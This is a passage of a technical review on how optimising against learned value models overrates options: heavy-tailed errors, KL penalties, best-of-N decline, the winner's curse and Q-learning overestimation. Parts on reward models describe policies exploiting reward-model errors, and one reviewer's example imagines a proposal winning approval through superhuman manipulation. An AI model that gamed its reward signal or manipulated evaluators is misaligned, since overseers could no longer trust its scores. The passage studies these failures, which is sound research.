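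- If X is subexponential, and t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p > 1, the average true value of the selected options returns to E[V], the average without any selection.

Being subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The other condition requires the error's tail to be heavier than the value's by more than a factor of t.

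An option worth v passes the threshold t if its error X is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the frequency of options worth v by P(X ≥ t − v), and how strongly it favours better options depends on how fast this probability rises with v. If the errors are standard normal, an option that needs an error above 4 is 110 times as likely to pass as one that needs an error above 5, and this advantage grows as t rises. If the tail instead falls as 1/x³, an option that needs an error above 99 is only 3% likelier to pass than one that needs an error above 100, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as t rises.

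Thomas and Kwa first published the full proof of the heavy-tailed result in a technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions. Ordinary values keep their original proportions because the error's tail is almost flat across them. Very low values are rare to begin with and require an even larger error to pass. Values near t are rare because V's tail is lighter. Values between the ordinary ones and those near t require both V and X to be fairly large, which is less likely than one enormous X.

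If the true value V has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error X, harder search instead selects for high true value, and the error of the selected option returns to its average. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a problem only when their tail is heavy relative to that of the true values.

Errors with exponential tails are light-tailed, but they don't satisfy the condition for unlimited growth. If the error's tail falls as e^(−x), an extra unit of true value makes an option e times as likely to pass the threshold, however high the threshold is. If true values follow a unit normal distribution, the average true value of the selected options therefore approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

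Independent errors can make a search useless, but they can't make its result worse than a random choice. P(X ≥ t − v) never falls as v rises, so worse options are never more likely to be selected. The same argument applies to best-of-N. One commenter on the 2023 post objected to the word "catastrophic" because a return to the starting point isn't very bad. The authors replied that they meant it as in "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing one skill while learning another. They added that a random outcome could be a disaster if a very capable system produced it.

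### A KL penalty with heavy-tailed scores

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which is a value model fitted to human or other judgements of outputs. They usually penalise moving away from the original model, so training maximises E[U] − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With normal errors, a policy with a small KL divergence can't be overestimated by much, because the expected overestimate is at most σ√(2 KL). Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection disappears when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches the target within the limit.

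A new policy can raise the average score by increasing the probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scaling down the rest. Suppose the original scores have the tail P(U > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, outputs that score above 1,000 go from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average score rises by about the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the original scores were normal with a standard deviation of one, the same rise would require more than 110 nats.

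If true values are light-tailed, a policy this close to the original can gain hardly any V, so almost all the increase is error. A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post cites a later proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that limiting a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, does bound the gap between estimate and true value if the two are sufficiently correlated. That measure is far more sensitive to outputs that have become many times more likely. It is about 100,000 for the policy with t = 1,000 and about 100 million for t = 1,000,000.

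Independent light-tailed errors again give the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues show that if V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. That policy reweights each output in proportion to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy selects for value as strongly as if the estimates were perfect. This argument works only if the tails are lighter than exponential, because otherwise e^(U/β) has an infinite average once β is small.

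The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will reach them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence will both grow during training, which might allow true value to grow too. They expect failure to be more likely when developers hold the KL divergence fixed. In that case, a policy that already produces outputs with enormous errors raises its score more by enlarging those errors and sacrificing ordinary quality than by improving its answers.

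A designer can prevent this failure by compressing the scores into a bounded range. But compression does not change which option best-of-N picks, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

### What best-of-N returns as N grows

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, base their analysis of best-of-N on this dependence on order. Rank all the outputs a language model might produce for a question by their estimates, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let m(u) be the average true value of the outputs at rank u. The rank of the best of N outputs has density N u^(N−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, so its average true value is

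v(N) = ∫₀¹ m(u) N u^(N−1) du

At N = 64, nearly half the weight in this integral lies in the top 1% of ranks. A value model that orders ordinary answers well can therefore still give bad results if m(u) decreases at the highest ranks.

One more output changes the result only if it beats the current best, which gives

v(N + 1) − v(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dm(u)

The weight u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of each further output depends mostly on the ranks just above the current best. Gui and colleagues prove that v(N) can't have more turning points than m(u). If higher-scoring outputs are always at least as good on average as lower-scoring ones, drawing more outputs never lowers v(N).

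A test on K outputs per question can't rule out a decline at some N above K. For example, if m(u) drops only in the top ten-thousandth of the ranks, the best of 100 outputs falls there 1% of the time, while the best of 10,000 falls there 63% of the time.

Gui and colleagues first assume that true values lie between fixed limits and that the error is independent of them. Under these assumptions, whether m(u) turns down depends on how fast the error's density falls at extreme values. If it eventually falls by a factor of e^λ per unit, an extra unit of true value makes an extreme score e^λ times as likely. The last column of the table shows this for answers that are either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), from a model that is right half the time.

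| Errors | λ | Average true value as N grows | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Unlimited | Approaches the highest possible value | Approaches 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 (exponential tails on both sides) | 1 | Levels off | Levels off at 73% |
| Student-t, Pareto or log-normal (heavy tails) | 0 | Returns to the unselected average | Returns to 50% |

With normal errors, harder search keeps improving true value, but the improvement becomes very slow. With heavy-tailed errors, if any N beats random choice, some finite N works best. Student-t errors resemble normal errors but have heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. For right-or-wrong answers with Student-t errors, the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and about 23 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these figures. Even a small proportion of heavy-tailed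 errors mixed in with normal ones eventually brings true value back to the average, and making that proportion smaller only delays the decline.

All three results change if the spread of the errors depends on true value. Let the error of an option worth v be normal with standard deviation σ(v). Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the true value of the option best-of-N picks converges to the v at which σ(v) is largest, provided there is only one such v. The density of a score s from an option worth v contains the factor exp(−(s − v)²/2σ(v)²). When s is very large, the exponent is roughly −s²/2σ(v)² + sv/σ(v)². The spread dominates because it affects the s² term, while v itself appears only in the smaller s term.

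If the poorest options have the largest errors, best-of-N therefore eventually does worse than random choice, even though every error is normally distributed and every estimate is unbiased. The earlier example with ten options shows the same effect in a small search. If we kept adding options of the same two kinds, the search would almost always pick one worth −20.

### Simulations and real answers

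Gui and colleagues tested the theory on 162 simulated combinations of true values, errors and correlation between estimate and value, with N up to 512. In the main set of 54, the true values were spread evenly over a bounded range, with a standard deviation of one. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a clear decline in true value. Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom did so at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

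A better value model delayed the decline and made it smaller. With the heaviest tails, a correlation of 0.5 gave a peak at N = 12 and a drop of 0.50 by N = 512. A correlation of 0.95 moved the peak to N = 32 and reduced the drop to 0.30. The decline also depended on the distribution of true values. It occurred in 28 of the 54 combinations with right-or-wrong answers and in 17 of the 54 with normal true values, where a high estimate can come from the tail of the true values as well as the tail of the errors.

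Another 12 simulations used normal errors whose spread depended on true value. In the six runs where good options had the largest errors, results were still improving at N = 512. In the six where poor options had the largest errors, four declined. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations, which took best-of-N below random choice. Another of the four declined even though its value model had a rank accuracy of 83%, so a good score on ordinary comparisons did not prevent the decline.

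Results on real answers were more reassuring. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, giving 65 cases, using a public collection with 32 answers to each question, written by four language models from 2024. In 59 cases, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one set of Python programming problems. On those problems, accuracy with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy was highest with no selection and had fallen by 7.6 to 17.1 points by N = 32.

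The wrong programs near the top of the ranking looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function, but less likely to contain examples or tests. The failures also depended on which model had written the code. The programs Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

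A separate experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones. Four reward models scored the answers, and none showed a clear decline as N grew when given both question and answer. When the models were given only the answers, Tulu-3 8B peaked at N = 4 on the competition problems and lost 6.0 points by N = 256. Removing the question had also changed the layout of the input, and the clear decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout and replaced the question with a note that it was missing. The unfamiliar layout may therefore have caused much of the decline.

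Gui and colleagues also tested whether they could use labelled answers to predict a decline. On half the questions, they compared the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer, and capped N if the top eighth was worse. On the other half, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six failing cases and by 0.85 points over all 65. A softer selection rule, which sometimes picks lower-scoring answers, did about as well. Ordinary rank accuracy was almost as good as the new test at predicting where a cap would help.

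Rank accuracy worked so well because the six failing reward models were bad at judging code in general, with rank accuracies between 39% and 54%. So the collection contains no clear example of the failure that the theory gives most reason to worry about, a value model that is good at ordinary comparisons and wrong only about the options it scores highest. Such a failure would also have been hard to detect with only 32 answers per question.

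### When error depends on value

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models from 2023, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the result for Starling on random text was ambiguous. A search for unusually high-scoring inputs also found no score high enough to overcome a KL penalty. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the sample is too small to reveal errors that occur once in a million outputs.

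Light-tailed errors that are independent of value can't explain why Gao and colleagues found that strong optimisation against a reward model eventually makes the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on value, because outputs that a reward model badly overrates may have features that people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

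A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post had already objected to the assumption of independence. People choose a proxy because it tracks value in ordinary circumstances, but in other circumstances the connection can disappear or reverse. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world where most of the faces are inanimate copies. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that uses superhuman manipulation to win approval. Another commenter thought dependence was a much more likely cause of catastrophic failure than heavy tails.

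The authors agreed that independence is a strong assumption and that the kind of failure the reviewer raised is probably more important overall. They had wanted to show that search can fail even when the error is independent of value, and they expected similar theorems to hold under weaker assumptions.

The paper's own counterexample shows that one natural way to weaken the assumption fails. Suppose the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but its spread may vary. Let V be a unit normal, and let X be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every option had errors with variance 4, strong selection would raise true value without limit. Here the estimates are exact for options worth more than 1, but a hard enough search stops finding those options. An estimate of 10 could come from an option worth 10, but it is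 much more likely to come from an option worth about 1 with an error of about 9. The paper gives the limit of true value as zero. It is actually 1, because among the options with errors, those worth close to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high estimate. The paper's conclusion still holds, since true value stops growing.

A search over unbiased estimates can even do worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in which the worst options have the largest errors. For instance, an option worth −100 might be estimated at 200 half the time and −400 the other half. The estimates average −100, but the search picks the option when the estimate is 200.

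Dependence between error and true value can also reverse the role of the tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi study true values that can't fall below zero, with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be large when true value is small. Strong selection then drives true value to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. With a smallest possible error of 1 and a threshold of 10, their formula gives an average true value of 0.01 for one tail and 0.001 for a lighter one.

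The same paper shows that when V and X are jointly normal, dependence between them can't cause a delayed failure, in which true value first rises and then falls as search gets harder. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, each extra point of estimated value adds an average of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of true value. This ratio is the same at every level of selection. If it is negative, search lowers true value on average even with two options, and an ordinary test of the value model would show this. A delayed failure requires some other pattern, such as errors that grow as options get worse.

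The programming results of Gui and colleagues support the reviewer. If a reward model's errors are independent of whether a program is correct, best-of-N can't do worse than random choice, whatever the tails of those errors. But with Starling-7B as the reward model, best-of-N scored 16.5 points below random choice at N = 32, so the model's errors must have depended on whether the programs were correct.

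## How the form of the value model and the accuracy of its training change the bias

The reward models that overrated polished but faulty programs acquired that error in training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists the three sources that learning theory gives for such errors. Approximation error arises because no function of the model's form matches the true values exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are a limited and often unrepresentative sample. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit. Any of the three can push a poor option to the top of the ranking, but more data of the same kind reduces only estimation error.

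### Trading data against options

Suppose a company tests each of n options m times and averages the results. If a single test has a standard deviation of s, each estimate has σ = s/√m, and the bound σ√(2 ln n) on the expected overestimate becomes s√(2 ln n/m). Squaring n doubles ln n, so doubling m leaves the bound unchanged. For normal errors, the exact increase in m needed is slightly more than double. Going from 1,000 options to a million raises the expected largest error by half, so the company needs 2.25 times as many tests per option to cancel the increase. The same relationship holds for a learned model if its error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of training examples.

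By this calculation, a small amount of extra data can protect against a large search if the errors are independent and light-tailed, and if they shrink at every option as data accumulate. The last condition fails when the search leaves the region the data cover.

Suppose a streaming service fits a straight line to a subscriber's ratings and finds that she rates longer films more highly. The films she has rated average 100 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. If her taste really follows a line, the standard error of a prediction z standard deviations from the average length is √(1 + z²) times the standard error at the average. For a 200-minute film, z is 10, so the standard error is about ten times as large, and the service would need about 100 times as many ratings to make up for it. If she in fact loses patience after two and a half hours, no number of ratings of films of ordinary length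 will reveal it. Because the line slopes upward, a search for the highest prediction will still pick the longest film in the catalogue.

### Many small errors in a linear model

An invented example shows how small errors can add up when options have many features. Each option is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), whose squares sum to at most one, so the options fill a ball of radius one. The true value is V(x) = w·x, meaning w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where the weight vector w has length 1. The best option is x = w, which is worth 1. Training estimates the weights as w + e, where the components of e are independent normal errors with standard deviation τ. The error in the estimated value of option x is then e·x.

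Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional unit ball lies near its surface, so a random option has length close to 1 and its error has a standard deviation of about τ. With τ = 0.01, the model's estimate for a random option is typically off by about 0.01.

The search picks the option that points in the same direction as w + e, because this gives the largest U. That largest U is the length of w + e, whose square is 1 + 2w·e + |e|². The middle term averages zero and is small, and |e|² is close to dτ². Therefore

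U ≈ √(1 + dτ²)

The chosen option is (w + e)/|w + e|, so its true value is (1 + w·e)/|w + e|, which gives

V ≈ 1/√(1 + dτ²)

The disappointment is the difference, dτ²/√(1 + dτ²).

| Dimension (d) | Typical error of a random option | Estimate of the chosen option | Its true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With 10,000 dimensions, each weight is still off by only about 0.01, but the search can shift every coordinate a little in the direction of that weight's error. The largest error anywhere in the ball is the length of e, about τ√d = 1, which is a hundred times the typical error. A search that only sampled random options would almost never find an error close to that size. The best of a million random options would have an estimate of about 0.07, and half of that would be error.

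With 10,000 dimensions, an error of 0.01 is about as large as the differences between the true values of random options, so the correlation between estimate and true value is 0.71, compared with 0.995 for 100 dimensions. A tester would get some warning from the correlation, but not from the size of the errors alone.

If τ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training examples, the disappointment depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples. A hundred times as many dimensions then requires a hundred times as much data to keep the disappointment the same. This agrees with the trade-off between data and options, because doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of distinct neighbourhoods in the search space.

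In the example, training estimates every weight equally well. Suppose instead that d = 100, but the training options hardly vary along one dimension, so the error in that weight has a standard deviation of 1. This makes little difference on options like the training ones, because they all have nearly the same value on that dimension. But the search can move along it, so the average disappointment rises from 0.01 to nearly 0.6.

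### Models that are too rigid or too flexible

In the linear example, the model has the right form, so the whole bias comes from badly estimated weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) describes an experiment that removes the noise and varies the model's form.

In their example, an agent's state s is a number between −6 and 6, and the agent has ten actions. All ten have the same true value in any state, either sin(s) or 2e^(−s²). For each action, the researchers fitted a separate polynomial to the exact true values at 11 whole-number states. Each fit included −6 and 6 but left out two neighbouring states: −5 and −4 for the first action, −4 and −3 for the second, and so on.

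A polynomial of degree 6 was too rigid to pass through all of these points, so it was wrong even in some states where the researchers had supplied the correct value. A polynomial of degree 9 was flexible enough to fit the points, but it strayed further from the true curve between them. With either degree, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state, and the overestimate was larger with degree 9.

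The bias appeared because the gaps in the data were in different places for different actions, so in most states at least one polynomial was too high. If the researchers had used the same 11 states for every action, the ten polynomials would have been identical, and taking the maximum would have added nothing to their shared error. The measurements had no noise, so repeating them at the same states would have produced the same polynomials and the same overestimates.

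Sampling the missing states would help the flexible polynomial most. The rigid one would keep much of its error however many states the researchers sampled, because no polynomial of degree 6 matches the shape of the true value function.

Van Hasselt and his co-authors also prove a lower limit on the overestimate that holds whatever the source of the error. Suppose m actions have equal true values, the errors in their estimated values sum to zero, and the average squared error is C. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

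To see why, suppose no error exceeds a. Since the errors sum to zero, their squares add up to the most when m − 1 of them equal a and the last equals −(m − 1)a. The average squared error, C, is therefore at most (m − 1)a², so a is at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions, the overestimate is at least a third of the root-mean-square error. It is usually much larger, because the minimum occurs only when nine actions are overestimated equally and the tenth is underestimated by nine times as much.

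This result applies to a single trained model, whereas the proof for unbiased estimates averages over repeated training. The errors can be correlated in any way, as long as they sum to zero.

### Accurate models with false promises

Companies and public agencies often fit a model to past data, choose the policy it rates highest, and then report its prediction as the expected benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines four common defences of this practice. Three are that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, that the past data came from random assignment, and that the model has the right form. The fourth is sample splitting, in which one model chooses the policy and a second, trained on separate data, evaluates it.

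In the paper's first construction (Proposition 1), an analyst chooses a dose t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at dose t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum dose. The analyst has unlimited noise-free data on random doses and uses least squares to fit a straight line through the origin. The fitted line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts (1 + t₀)/2 times the peak outcome, so the analyst picks the maximum dose and gets an outcome of zero.

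Suppose the peak is 100 and lies at t₀ = 0.99. The analyst expects 99.5 and gets 0, although the line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes across random doses and has a root-mean-square error of only 5.8. Moving the peak closer to the maximum dose makes the average error as small as we like, while the disappointment approaches 100. Random assignment does not help because the doses were already random. Sample splitting does not help either, because with unlimited data the model fitted to the second sample is the same line.

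Bastani and colleagues also call this model well calibrated, meaning that at each predicted value, the average outcome matches the prediction. That holds closely for most doses. But in the top 1% of doses, the predictions average 99 and the outcomes average 50, so checking only the highest predictions would expose the problem. The sudden drop is artificial, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. A model with many inputs has more places to be wrong, so less extreme errors can have the same effect.

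The second construction gives the model the right form. Each refugee has a score x, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and goes to location A or B. The outcome is bx plus noise in either location, so no assignment is better than any other. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights to keep them stable. The model has one weight on x that applies in both locations and another that applies only in B.

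Nearly all past refugees went to B, where the two weights always act together. The data therefore determine only their sum, b. The penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, because the squares of two weights of b/2 sum to b²/2, while those of weights b and 0 sum to b². The fitted model correctly predicts bx for B, but predicts bx/2 for A.

For a refugee with x = −1, the model predicts −b in B and −b/2 in A, so it recommends A. The true expected outcome is −b in both places. On average across all refugees, the recommended policy appears to gain b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but it gains nothing. A second model trained on fresh data splits the weight the same way, so it appears to confirm the false gain.

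Proposition 3 is the formal version of this claim. With a suitable penalty, the model's average error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows and retrained models agree more and more closely, but the false gain stays above a limit of about 0.13b. The result requires the share of refugees sent to A to shrink as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, the data would eventually separate the two weights and the bias would disappear.

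### Evidence from refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two used a model's predictions to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decision. The most common defence, made in 25 papers, was that the model was accurate. Most of the models were simple, such as linear regressions. The survey shows how many papers are exposed to the bias, but not how many of their reported gains are false.

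To see how large the bias could be, the researchers simulated a refugee resettlement programme with 43 locations. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place another 1,000. Employment depended on the person and on the location, but not on the match between them, so no assignment could raise the expected employment rate when every location was full. The models still predicted gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains from real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

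The false gain was extreme for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and moderate for random forests and a regularised logistic regression. The biases for the forests and the regression were larger in other versions of the simulation, so the paper warns against treating either as safe. Evaluating the policy with models trained on resampled data removed most of the bias for the forests in this simulation and reduced it for the boosted trees, but not for the regression.

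Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who were behind one of the real refugee-matching proposals, responded with new estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They returned to the data and models of their 2018 study, in which the employment rate was 33.7% and the original model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. They compared this with an estimate that uses no outcome model. It takes the refugees who happened to go to the recommended location and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be sent there. This model-free estimate was a gain of 14.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8). On newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points and the model-free estimate was 4.3 (interval −7.0 to 15.7).

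Other estimation methods gave gains of similar size, and several of their intervals excluded zero. This is evidence against the gain being entirely false, as it was in the simulation. But the intervals are wide enough that the model could still overstate the gain by half. The two papers are compatible, since Bastani and colleagues say their simulation does not prove the real policies ineffective.

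Regularisation, which is any technique that holds a model back from extreme predictions, can make a model understate some options and overstate others. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have understated the best matches because regularisation pulled all predictions towards the average. In the ridge example, it makes poor prospects look better than they are in the location with little data. When this pull is uneven, it can change which option ranks first.

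### What average test error leaves out

Suppose two value models predict a subscriber's ratings perfectly except for one film, which she would give one star. The first model predicts five stars for it and the second predicts minus three, so both have the same mean squared error. If she would give her favourite film 4.5 stars, the first model recommends the bad film and the second recommends her favourite.

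Ma and Zhao (2026) prove general versions of this in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. A model can explain nearly all the variation in true value and still give the worst option the highest estimate. The best option can also get the highest estimate however large the model's errors are, for example if the model adds the same large amount to every estimate.

Searching more options makes a rare error more likely to affect the choice. If a model badly overrates 1% of options and is right about the rest, a random set of 300 contains at least one overrated option 95% of the time, by the same formula as in the look-elsewhere effect. If the errors are large enough that overrated options always get higher estimates than good ones, the search picks an overrated option 95% of the time. The formula gives an upper limit on the chance of picking an overrated option, because such an option may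 still have a lower estimate than a good one.

Ma and Zhao tested real models on three problems for which they knew the true value of every option. In two, the task was to choose settings for machine learning programs, with 1,152 and 576 options, and in the third it was to choose among 15,625 neural network designs. They counted a choice as a failure if the model overrated the chosen option by more than a set tolerance, which was 5% of the range of true values in the first two problems.

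Two ridge regressions trained in the same way on the 576 settings overrated similar shares of random options by more than the tolerance, 24.7% for the first and 25.2% for the second. But when each model chose from 1,000 options, the first never failed and the second always did, a difference that testing on random options would not have revealed.

The form of the model also mattered. On the largest set of settings, random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to a third of random options, but their failures disappeared as the search widened. This is probably because both predict by averaging training values, so neither can predict a value above the highest in its training data. Ridge regression, a linear model, can predict higher values. On the neural network designs, it failed 95% of the time when choosing from 100 options and every time when choosing from 1,000.

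Across 432 trained models, Ma and Zhao compared the share of variation each model explained with the regret of its choices. The rank correlation between good fit and low regret was 0.59 to 0.80 for the program settings, but 0.33 to 0.38 for the network designs. They also tested each model by letting it choose from a random set, then checking how often a fresh random option was clearly better. That frequency had a rank correlation with regret of 0.89 to 0.99, or 0.80 to 0.94 with a more practical number of checks. The paper notes that some of this advantage arises because the test measures almost the same thing it is meant to predict.

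In some problems, no method can find a good option from the available data, even though a model can learn to predict well on average. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review proofs of this by Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer, among others. One concerns minimising a class of bowl-shaped functions with n inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. The number of random samples needed to predict the output accurately on average grows only as a power of n, and the minimum can be found quickly by querying the function directly. But no method limited to that many random samples can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum.

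Each of these functions depends on a hidden division of its inputs into groups. The samples reveal enough of the division to predict the output for nearly every option, but not the part that determines where the minimum is. The proof rules out any general theorem that good average prediction is enough for good optimisation, but Balkanski and Singer built the functions to be difficult, so it does not show that practical problems have the same difficulty.

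Qian and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that the model be accurate along the path the search takes, and prove that this is enough for several search methods, including gradient descent on bowl-shaped functions. A model can therefore be wrong about most of the search space without harm. In practice, though, the designer has to know roughly where the search will go before collecting the data.

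Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They derive an upper limit on how often a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. Three of its four terms cover the ranking errors on the training data, the flexibility of the model and the limited number of examples. The fourth covers the mismatch between the training data and the pairs of designs that matter. They identify this mismatch as the main source of error, and more data from the same source does not reduce it.

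Some researchers also argue for training models to rank designs instead of predicting their values, since a search uses only the order. Their theoretical case compares two upper limits, so it doesn't prove that ranking always works better. Ranking also doesn't remove the mismatch between the training data and the designs a search finds, because a model can still put designs unlike its training data in the wrong order.

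### Neural networks with many inputs

Small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can often change its output dramatically. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. In a comment on an online article about optimising a proxy, Sören Mind (2017) suggested that the same weakness explains many failures of search over a learned value model. A search that can adjust the input to a neural value model can produce adversarial examples by maximising the output. This requires many inputs, which he thought was why the failure does not appear in simple examples with normally distributed values and errors.

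The linear example supports part of this, because tiny shifts across 10,000 inputs, most of them irrelevant to any single error, added up to a large overestimate. But the chosen option was still worth 0.71, far more than a random one. Harder search lowers true value only if the link between estimate and truth weakens or reverses as the search gets harder. A neural network's estimates can behave very differently outside its training data.

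Offline design optimisation provides measured cases. The task is to find a better design, such as a molecule or a robot, using only a fixed set of past designs and their scores. The simplest method trains a neural network to predict the score, then runs gradient ascent on the prediction, starting from known designs. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compared it with other methods on seven tasks from a collection called Design-Bench. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers reported the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. Five of the results for plain gradient ascent were:

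| Task | Inputs | Best training design | Best design from gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 60 | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 56 | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 5,126 | 1.000 | 1.035 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA sequence) | 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 |

Ant is the clear failure. The network learned from 25,009 robot bodies, but the best of its 128 proposals scored about half as much as the best body in the training data. Better bodies existed, since several other methods found ones that scored above 0.8. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the score to 0.445, and using the lowest of their predictions raised it to 0.479, but both scores were still below that of the best training body. In a separate comparison, the true score from plain gradient ascent fell as the search took more steps.

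Gradient ascent beat the best training design on five of the seven tasks, including two on protein and RNA-related sequences that the table leaves out. The number of inputs doesn't explain the failures, because Superconductor has more inputs than Ant, and Hopper has far more.

But some of the successes are weak evidence. Nobody made the proposed superconductors. Their "true" scores came from a random forest fitted to past measurements, and *ExPT* (2023) excluded the task because those scores correlated only weakly with the measurements. It also excluded Hopper, because the scoring program's results did not match the scores in the dataset. Learned models supplied the scores for the protein and RNA-related tasks too. TF Bind 8 does not rely on a learned model for its scores, but it has only 4⁸ (65,536) possible sequences, so a search has little room to move far from its data.

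Five years later, *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes the basic method, gradient ascent on a single learned model, as the most common approach, and warns that it can move into regions where the model overestimates performance. Newer methods do better on the benchmark. Qian and colleagues compared 25 of them on five Design-Bench tasks. Their own had the best average rank, at 3.1, so even it was not the best on every task.

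Lyu and colleagues report that their ranking method beat twenty others, but they also identify a limit that no offline method can overcome. If the best designs are too far from anything in the training data, the data can't be used to tell whether a model's predictions for them are accurate or too optimistic. A method can either stay close to known designs and miss the best ones, or move away and risk choosing an overrated design.

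*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found high estimates alongside poor performance. It compares several ways of using the gradient of a Q function, a value model that estimates the total future reward from taking an action. One method produced higher estimates than picking the best of several sampled actions, but the agent that used it performed poorly. That method also chose actions less like those in the training data than any other gradient method tested.

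## Search and self-training with learned value functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of these agents train a Q function partly on its own highest estimates. An overestimate therefore misleads one choice and also raises the estimates for the states and actions that lead to it.

### How Q-learning passes errors on

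At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The true value of the action is r plus the discounted sum of all later rewards under the best possible play. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below one. Q(s, a) estimates this value, so it corresponds to U.

To observe the true value, the agent would have to play on to the end, and play perfectly. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins proposed in 1989, takes a shortcut. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

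r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in s′)

Q-learning trains its Q function towards a target made up of the observed reward r and the function's own discounted estimate for the best next action. Choosing that action is a small search over a learned value model. The search favours actions whose values are overestimated, so the target tends to be too high, but Q-learning treats it as correct.

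Suppose a robot walks through rooms A, B and C. Each room has two doors that lead to the same place, so both doors have the same true value. The robot earns 10 points for leaving room C and nothing before that, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Assume training always leaves one door's estimate 1 point above its target and the other's 1 point below.

| Room | True value of each door | Training target | Estimates for the two doors |
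|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 | 11 and 9 |
| B | 9 | 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 | 10.9 and 8.9 |
| A | 8.1 | 0.9 × 10.9 = 9.81 | 10.81 and 8.81 |

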